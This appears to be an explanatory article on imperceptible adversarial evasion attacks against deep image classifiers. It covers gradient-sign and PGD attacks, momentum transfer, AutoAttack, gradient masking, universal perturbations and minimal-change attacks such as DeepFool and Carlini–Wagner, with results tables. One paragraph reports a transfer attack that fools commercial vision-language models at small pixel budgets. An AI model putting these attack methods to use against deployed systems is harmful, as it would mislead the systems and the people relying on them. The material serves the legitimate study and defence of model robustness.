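# Imperceptible evasion attacks on deep networks: small pixel changes, geometric transformations and semantic edits

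## What an imperceptible evasion attack is

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model makes an error on it. The attack is imperceptible when a person looking at the altered input notices nothing wrong. In an example from the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), adding faint noise to a photograph of a pig makes a network classify it as an airliner, though the picture still looks like the same pig. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong but a person would still label it correctly. Such attacks also exist for sound, text and software, but researchers discuss imperceptibility mostly for images.

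### The classifier, and what the attacker changes

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. A classifier takes this list, x, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its prediction, f(x). The scores also depend on the network's parameters, θ, which can include many millions of numbers.

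Training sets those parameters by reducing a loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that is low when the scores favour the correct label y and high when they don't. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts the parameters by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled images.

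As Mądry and colleagues explain, an attack uses the same gradient computation as training, but the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image. The gradient has one entry for each of the 3,072 pixel values, and the sign of the entry shows whether raising that value would raise the loss. Changing the image in the direction that raises the loss often changes the network's answer, while random noise of the same size seldom does.

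NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes evasion from poisoning by when the attack happens. Poisoning tampers with the data, labels or model parameters during training, while evasion changes the inputs of a trained model and leaves the model itself unchanged. A backdoor attack needs both kinds of access, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later gives the model an input containing it.

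Attackers' goals also differ. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker, such as labeling a cat as a dog, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli instead use "error-specific" for a chosen wrong answer and "targeted" for attacks on particular chosen samples.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and see its scores, or only its final labels. One way to attack a black-box model is to build adversarial examples on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that they transfer to the real one. White-box access is a strong assumption,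 but NIST gives the main reason for making it, which is to test a system against the worst case.

### Two statements of the problem

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original, and ‖δ‖ for its size. Most work on the subject solves one of two problems. The fixed-budget problem sets a limit ε in advance and asks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

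The smallest-change problem sets no limit and asks how little will do:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Both problems also require the altered pixel values to stay within their valid range. In a targeted attack, which aims for a chosen label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t in the fixed-budget problem and replaces the condition in the smallest-change problem with f(x + δ) = t.

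The fixed-budget problem gives the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly at a chosen ε. The smallest-change problem gives each image's distance to the nearest error. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper on computing this distance quickly, defines it as the classifier's robustness at that image. Exact distances would also give the share at any ε, since an image whose nearest error is 0.5 away can be attacked at every budget of 0.5 or more.

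Exact distances to the nearest adversarial example are not routinely available for large networks. The loss is a bumpy function of the image, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that computing robustness within a norm budget is NP-hard in general, so researchers use approximate searches. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also fail because the search was poor. Robustness figures obtained by attacking a model are therefore upper bounds, and a better attack can lower them.

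The two problems also suit different purposes. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. An attacker who is allowed a larger change does better to use all of it and make the model confidently wrong, because a slight adjustment to the model would reverse an answer that had only just flipped. In their view, the smallest change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity but a poor test of its security. That seems right for security, though much of the interest in these images has had other motives.

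### Spam, malware and ostriches

The smallest-change problem goes back at least to work on spam filtering in 2004. Spammers had learned to get past filters by inserting innocent words into their emails. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives each such edit a cost and finds the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost version of an email that the filter would let through. The spammer in this model makes the edits only if they cost less than the gain from getting through, and would not edit an email so heavily that it no longer sold anything.

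The filter in that work was simple, and for some years researchers hoped that more complicated, nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear classifier. But they had not designed the strategy for nonlinear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues designed one that was, which follows the gradient, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), a paper first presented in 2013 and posted online later. They posed the fixed-budget problem almost in its present form, as minimising the classifier's "malicious" score while staying within a distance d_max of the original file.

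Their classifiers judged a PDF by how often it contained each of about a hundred keywords. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, so the attack could only add keywords, and d_max was the number of additions allowed. A linear classifier almost always failed after five to ten additions. Against neural networks, following the gradient alone often stalled because the score was nearly flat around many files, so the attack needed an extra term that drew each file towards the keyword counts of legitimate ones. Without that term, an attacker who had no access to the classifier and trained a surrogate on 100 samples did only slightly worse than one who had access. Biggio and colleagues also made a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7, but they did not try to hide the change, and distance in their problem represented the attacker's effort.

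Human perception became relevant to evasion attacks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to find out what deep networks had learned, and expected that the smallest image change needed to alter the label would visibly affect the object or its background. They searched for such changes with an approximate optimiser called L-BFGS, and the changes they found were almost invisible. The image network AlexNet classified every altered picture in one set of randomly chosen photographs as an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with different settings or training data. Szegedy and colleagues named these images "adversarial examples".

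They also introduced the term "imperceptible", which their introduction uses for the same perturbations that their abstract calls "hardly perceptible". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) define the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case", without mentioning an observer. *DeepFool* describes them as "very small and often imperceptible", and NIST also uses the qualifier "often". Neither optimisation problem includes a human observer, so both use the size ‖δ‖ as a proxy for what a person would notice.

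### Measuring the size of a change

Four common measures of the size of a change are known as Lp norms, although L0, which counts the changed values, is not strictly a norm because doubling a change does not double the count. The table shows all four measures for three changes to a 32×32 colour image with values between 0 and 1. The first moves every value by 8/255, a common limit for attacks. The second changes a single value from 0 to 1. The third shifts a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel.

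| Norm | What it measures | Every value moved by 8/255 | One value moved from 0 to 1 | Stripes shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 | 3,072 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 96.4 | 1 | 3,072 |
| L2 | straight-line length: the root of the summed squares | 1.74 | 1 | 55.4 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 | 1 |

The L2 figure of 1.74 is 8/255 multiplied by the square root of 3,072. This figure grows with image size. The same faint change to a 224×224 picture has an L2 length of about 12.2, so an L2 budget means little without the image size.

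The choice of norm determines how the attacker changes the image. An L∞ or L2 limit favours slight changes across the whole image, while an L1 limit, according to Biggio and Roli, leads to large changes in a few pixels that resemble salt-and-pepper noise.

None of the four distances measures how different two images look to a person. The shifted stripes are as far from the original as any image can be on every row of the table, yet a viewer would struggle to tell the two apart. Stripes are an extreme case, but Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about ordinary photographs, where a one-pixel shift is subtle to the eye and large in any Lp norm. Images at the same L2 distance from a photograph can also differ widely in appearance, with some looking nearly identical to it and others badly damaged. A small enough budget does guarantee an invisible change, but it also excludes many changes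 that people would overlook.

### Moving and recolouring instead of adding

Geometric and semantic attacks target some of those. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, write the smallest-change problem in a form that covers these attacks. Let T_r(x) be the image x after a transformation with parameters r. The problem is then to minimise the size of r subject to f(T_r(x)) ≠ f(x). Setting T_r(x) = x + r gives the pixel attack. For a rotation combined with a shift, r consists of an angle and two distances, so it has three numbers instead of 3,072. The fixed-budget problem generalises in the same way, with limits on the angle and the shift replacing ε.

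Size must then be defined differently, because a rotation in degrees can't be added to a shift in pixels. Fawzi and colleagues describe one measure, which is how much the picture's appearance changes along the shortest path of intermediate transformations from the original to the altered version. A simpler option is to limit each parameter separately.

In a semantic attack, r describes something people have a word for, such as the colour of a wall or of someone's hair. Some attacks change the compressed internal description from which an image generator produces a picture. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) observe that these attacks may still limit the norm of the change to that description, but they don't limit the resulting change in pixels. The researchers call the results unrestricted adversarial examples. Without a pixel limit, something else has to ensure that the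 picture looks natural and keeps its label.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers now use the word "imperceptible" in several senses. Gilmer and colleagues categorize what an attacker may submit, and three of their categories correspond to attacks that papers call imperceptible.

An altered image may be *indistinguishable* from its original, so that a person who sees both side by side cannot tell which is which. It may be *unsuspicious*, passing for an ordinary picture when seen alone, though a comparison would reveal the change. Or it may only be *label-preserving*, so that people still name the same object even if the tampering is obvious. A pirate who crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter only needs the image to be label-preserving, because viewers will tolerate the cropping.

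Indistinguishability is the strictest of these conditions. If the original was an ordinary photograph, an altered version that viewers can't tell from it also keeps its label and arouses no suspicion. The other two conditions don't imply each other, and meeting both doesn't guarantee indistinguishability. A portrait whose hair has been changed from brown to black keeps its label and arouses no suspicion, but nobody would confuse it with the original side by side. A photograph with heavy speckle keeps its label but looks tampered with. A clean photograph of a dog, substituted for one of a cat, arouses no suspicion but changes the correct label, so a classifier that answers "dog" is correct.

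Pixel attacks usually aim to make the altered image indistinguishable from the original, using the norm of the change as a proxy. Most geometric attacks aim only for an image that looks plausible. A photograph rotated by twenty degrees plainly differs from the upright one, but it is meant to look like a picture taken at a tilt. Only very slight warps are meant to pass a direct comparison with the original. Semantic attacks aim for an image that doesn't arouse suspicion. In all three families the correct label must stay the same, and a large enough transformation can change it, as when a half-turn makes a 6 into a 9.

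Fazlija and colleagues define a testable criterion for a successful semantic attack. The label most people give must stay the same, the model must get it wrong, and people's average rating of how modified the altered images look must be within a tolerance Δ of their rating for unaltered images from the same source. They set Δ at 0.2 on their rating scale. Using the same source matters because many pictures in ImageNet, the standard photo collection, are old, badly lit and low in resolution, and an altered image doesn't have to look better than those.

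Automatic scores for imperceptibility also mix its different meanings. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, lists PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID as measures of imperceptibility. The first three compare an altered image with its original, so they bear on indistinguishability. PSNR measures pixel error, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares a network's internal features. FID compares the features of a collection of generated images with those of real ones, which is closer to testing whether the images look natural. A good score for indistinguishability is weak evidence that images look natural, and a good score for naturalness is weak evidence that they are indistinguishable from their originals.

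Gilmer and colleagues note that whether an observer can distinguish two images also depends on how long they have to look and whether they are trying to find a difference. Fazlija and colleagues found that the attack papers they reviewed often skipped human observers or relied on automatic scores alone. They showed the output of six semantic attacks to 346 people, and none of the attacks met their standard.

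## Experiments with a fixed pixel budget

With an L∞ budget, an attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an attacker can use a single gradient calculation to choose the direction of each change and cause errors in a wide variety of models. Most later fixed-budget attacks repeat this step or improve on it.

### One signed step

Their reasoning starts from a linear model, which scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. Call the list of weights w. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change to its pixel value. To raise the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so that δ = ε·sign(w). Every term in the sum then pushes the score the same way, and it rises by

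ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ, and the attacker changes the score by about 120,000εσ. Noise that moves each value by +ε or −ε at random typically changes it by ε‖w‖₂ (the root-mean-square figure), which is about 388εσ. The attacker's perturbation therefore has about 310 times the effect, although it moves no pixel value further than the noise does. For n values the ratio is √(2n/π), whatever ε and σ are, so it is only about 44 for a 32×32 colour image.

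In a deep network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation, while the earlier L-BFGS search needed many. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image network, gave to a photograph. They limited the change in each pixel value to ε = 0.007, which is about one brightness level out of 256 on that network's input scale.

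They also proposed that this near-linear behaviour is the main reason adversarial examples exist. Designers favour nearly linear components because they are easy to train, but these components also let many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the idea on networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions of image space. The original and the altered image lay in different regions, and the signed-gradient direction crossed more boundaries between regions than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the hypothesis. The result rules out exact linearity, but the attack only requires the slope to stay roughly the same, and counting boundaries doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each one. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*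 (2022) still says that approximate linearity explains, qualitatively, why adversarial examples are common and why fast algorithms find them.

### Many small steps

A single large step uses the gradient at the original image, which becomes less accurate as the image moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took steps of one brightness level at a time and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point. Researchers call the result projected gradient descent, or PGD, and it works as follows:

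1. Add to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move each value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Clip any value that has left the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

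For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the random start might move a pixel from 100 to 105 on the 0–255 scale. Two upward steps would take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection would bring it back to 108.

The loss has many local peaks, so PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

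Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared one signed step with ten in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that their networks had classified correctly. The table lists their results for Inception v3, a Google image network, alongside other early white-box results. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes.

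| Attack | Network and images | Budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step, Goodfellow and colleagues | Logistic regression, MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 98.4% | 1% |
| One signed step, Mądry and colleagues | Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 6.4% |
| One signed step, Dong and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet | 16/255 | 100% | 27.7% |
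| Ten signed steps, Dong and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet | 16/255 | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, Mądry and colleagues | Adversarially trained network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

These older results established that an undefended network has almost no resistance to a white-box attack at such budgets. Smaller budgets also do damage, as Kurakin and colleagues found when a single step with ε = 2/255 roughly halved Inception v3's accuracy across the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the success rate of one-step attacks fell once ε became large, while repeated steps soon reached 100%. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the assumption of linearity, which holds less well further from the image.

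### Momentum and transfer

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones, which is a drawback for an attacker who can't see the target's gradients. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, since the repeated steps exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks don't share.

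Their remedy is momentum. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by the L1 norm stops an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Setting μ = 0 gives the ordinary iterative attack, and μ = 1, the value that transferred best, weights every past gradient equally. When Dong and colleagues built adversarial examples on Inception v3 at 16/255 and tested them on its successor, Inception v4, one step succeeded on 28.2% of images, ten ordinary steps on 22.8%, and ten steps with momentum on 48.8%. Averaging the scores of three surrogates raised the success rate with momentum to 87.9% against an Inception v3 that the attack had not used.

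The method won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winning untargeted attack succeeded 78% of the time, averaged over the submitted defences, compared with 35% for the one-step baseline.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests a targeted transfer attack on three commercial vision-language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded on 4% of a 100-pair test set at a pixel budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. This attacker had no access to the models' gradients and needed a particular wrong answer, so the lower rates at small budgets don't show that these models resist attack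 better than Inception v3 did.

### AutoAttack

On many networks, PGD is not close to the best possible gradient attack, contrary to Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute much of this shortfall to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. They combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning and counts the network as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds.

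One component, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore the permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it restarts from the best image found so far.

Another component runs Auto-PGD with a different loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein's replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is immune to such rescaling. If z lists the scores, z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, then

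DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Rescaling the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss does not change. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries nine wrong labels in turn.

Of the remaining components, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, which counts as a success if it fits the budget. Square Attack makes random changes guided only by the network's scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

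The table shows why AutoAttack needs all four of its attacks. It gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, with a pixel budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. One network is the public version of Mądry et al.'s, and the other three come from defence papers by Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al.

| Network | No attack | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
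|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

Mądry and colleagues' network gives similar results under every gradient attack, as their restart experiment suggests. On Pang and colleagues' network, changing only the loss reduced accuracy from 89.5% to zero. FAB had no effect on Xiao and colleagues' network, where random search did better than any gradient attack. For 48 of 49 defended networks, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

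### When an attack fails

Gradient masking is a common reason for an attack to miss adversarial examples. The network can still be made to err, but its gradients no longer lead towards the errors. Kurakin and colleagues explain in their competition report that such a defence breaks the attacker's optimiser without moving the network's decision boundaries much. Adversarial examples built on another network can therefore still work against it.

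*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that had just appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method withstood white-box attack, but seven of the methods relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

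Each attack depended on how the defence disrupted the gradient. Some defences clean the image before classifying it, using a step that has no usable gradient. The attacker runs this step normally to get the network's answer, but computes the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. This works because the cleaned image closely resembles the original. Other defences transform the image at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence runs a long optimisation loop on its input, which can make the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a new variable. This variable is chosen so that the loop leaves the resulting images unchanged and the gradient no longer has to pass through it. Four of the broken defences had claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 at a pixel budget of 0.031, and the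 adapted attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. Adversarial training, which did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
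- An unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%.

Mądry and colleagues give an example of the last sign. One defence paper reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The paper's attack must therefore have missed changes that would fool the network.

A defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients, because the checks don't cover every form of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warning that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They were concerned with defences that inject random noise into the network.

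A defence's measured accuracy depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. In the 2017 competition, the winning defence classified 95% of altered images correctly on average, but only 12% under the attack that worked best against it. Designers can also test their defence with an attack that isn't adapted to it. In such a test in *DRIFT* (2025), a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, kept 68.3% accuracy with a pixel budget of 8/255 and 63.0% with 16/255. *DRIFT* describes these figures as an upper bound on robustness and refers readers to its tests with adapted attacks for a stricter assessment.

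### One pattern for many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would change a network's answer on most photographs. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images. When the pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the pattern if it exceeds the budget. It keeps going through the images until the pattern works on enough of them.

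With a budget of 10/255 and 10,000 training images, the patterns changed the label of 78% to 94% of ImageNet validation images, depending on which of six networks they targeted. None of these images had been used to build the patterns. A pattern built from only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed GoogLeNet's label for more than 30% of new images. Patterns built for one network also worked on others, with success rates from 39% to 74%.

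An attacker can compute one pattern in advance and add it to any picture. Networks mostly gave the altered images one of a few labels, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space. Further training on images with such patterns gave limited protection. For one network, a newly computed pattern still changed 76% of labels, down from 94%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the patterns "quasi-imperceptible" and illustrate this with example pictures. They chose a budget of 10 because it is small compared with the largest pixel value in a typical image, about 250. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) observes that people can often slightly perceive a distortion of this size, about 4% of the pixel range.

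### Where the customary budgets came from

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because an 8-bit image discards finer detail. This would justify a much smaller budget than the usual ones, which are 4, 8 and 16 times that size. In their own MNIST experiments they used 0.25, because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after such a change. This supports the claim that the change preserves the label, but not that it is invisible.

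The limit of 16/255 goes back to *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2/255 to 128/255 but kept to 16/255 or less because people see such changes as "a small noise (if perceived at all)" and because the attacks still caused many errors. They cite no test with observers. The same three researchers helped to organise the 2017 competition, which drew its budgets at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on competition attacks, says a limit of 4 to 16 ensured that distortions were "visually imperceptible", which is a stronger claim than Kurakin and colleagues made. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) adopted 16/255 simply as the "competition distortion bound". It was also the default budget in the 2026 attack on commercial models.

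Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 without explaining the number in their main text. They say only that the permitted changes should capture "perceptual similarity", and they leave better measures of it to future research. Later defences claimed robustness at the same budget, so researchers attacking them used it too. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, then made it the standard for CIFAR-10, with 4/255 for ImageNet. The origin of 4/255 is harder to trace, though it was the smallest budget in the 2017 competition. RobustBench takes its thresholds from earlier work and describes them as small enough that the true label should stay the same, which is a weaker condition than invisibility.

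Researchers disagree about how visible these pixel budgets are. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts chose 16/255 as an imperceptible level for altered ballots. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), however, used 8/255 to show people what a "highly perturbed" photograph looks like. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also attacks models at 8/255, notes that the change is visible on close inspection in a minority of images, and makes "no claim of invisibility".

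## Experiments that look for the smallest change

Attacks that look for the smallest change estimate the distance from each image to the nearest input that the network misclassifies. The estimate depends on how well the attack searches and how it measures distance.

### From L-BFGS to DeepFool

The L-BFGS optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used can keep pixel values within their valid range, but it can't directly enforce the condition that the network must answer with a chosen label t. They therefore moved that condition into the quantity to be minimised:

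minimise c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t)

The second term falls as the network favours t more strongly, and the constant c sets how much the size of the change matters. The search was repeated with different values of c to find the smallest change that still produced the label. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but it is not convex for deep networks.

The changes that made AlexNet misclassify 64 photographs had an average root-mean-square size of 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, less than two brightness levels out of 255. Fooling networks trained on MNIST digits took larger changes, between 0.058 and 0.14. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right.

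*DeepFool* replaces most of this searching with geometry. Take a classifier with two inputs and the score

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

The classifier gives one label when its score f is positive and another when f is negative, so its decision boundary is the line f = 0. At the point (2, 1), f is 5, and the attacker has to bring it down to zero to reach the boundary.

In L2, the smallest change is perpendicular to the boundary, along the weights (3, 4). Its length is the score divided by the length of the weights, 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1. In L∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker lowers both inputs equally. Lowering both by one unit reduces the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so lowering each by 5/7 is enough. In L1, the changes add up, so the attacker changes only x₂, which has the larger weight, and must lower it by 5/4. The table gives the size of each solution in all three norms.

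| Change to (x₁, x₂) | Boundary point reached | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8) | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.40 | **1.00** | 0.80 |
| (−5/7, −5/7) | (9/7, 2/7) | 1.43 | 1.01 | **0.71** |
| (0, −5/4) | (2, −1/4) | **1.25** | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Each change is the smallest by one of the three measures but not by the other two. The attacker can succeed by changing a single input, and lowering x₂ by 5/4 counts the same in L0 as lowering x₁ by 5/3.

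DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and moves the image to where the decision boundary would then be. Because the real boundary is curved, it repeats this step until the label changes. With many classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary of every other class at each step and moves toward the nearest one. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to carry the image across the boundary. The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

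DeepFool was still much faster than L-BFGS. On one CIFAR-10 network, its changes averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length and took about a second each, against 2.4% and more than 50 seconds for L-BFGS. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19%, compared with 4.7% for one signed-gradient step. The GoogLeNet comparison favors DeepFool, because the signed step used the same ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and spreads its changes in a way that suits L∞ rather than L2.

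### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the L-BFGS formulation and examined each of its parts. They wrote the problem as

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·g(x + δ)

where c now weights the error term instead of the distance. They tried seven versions of g. The worst needed changes about three times as large as the best, and the worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had used.

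Their explanation concerns the search's first steps. A confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes, so the gradient of a loss computed from them is tiny near the original image. In their measurements it was about one millionth there and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to get the search moving is then far too large once it has moved, and the search rushes towards the target label with little regard for distance. The raw scores z, from which the network computes its probabilities, change almost linearly along the way. Carlini and Wagner therefore used

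g(x′) = max(highest other score − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, this term is positive while another label scores higher than the target and zero once the target's score matches the highest of the others. After that, the search only reduces the size of the change. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target's score exceeds every other label's by at least κ, so the network misclassifies the image more confidently and the image is more likely to fool other networks.

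The second part was the valid pixel range. Clipping values after each step disrupts optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner replaced the image with a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives valid pixels, and the optimiser can move w freely.

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses a constant, c, to balance changing the label against keeping the change to the image small. If c is too small, the search never changes the label; if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger changes. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to look for the smallest c that worked. When comparing loss terms, they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps for each.

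This method works directly for L2, but for L∞ an optimiser can oscillate between two pixels, lowering the larger change while the other grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fell below it. The table gives their average results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. The hardest target is the worst of 100 labels tried.

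| Attack | Measure | Any wrong label | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Repeated signed steps | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L0, in pixels | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

A change with an L2 length of 0.32, spread evenly over the 268,203 values of such an image, alters each value by about a sixth of a brightness level. Image files can only store whole levels, so the attack has to round its result. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, the attack adjusts single pixels until it does. Rounding mattered little for earlier attacks because they made larger changes.

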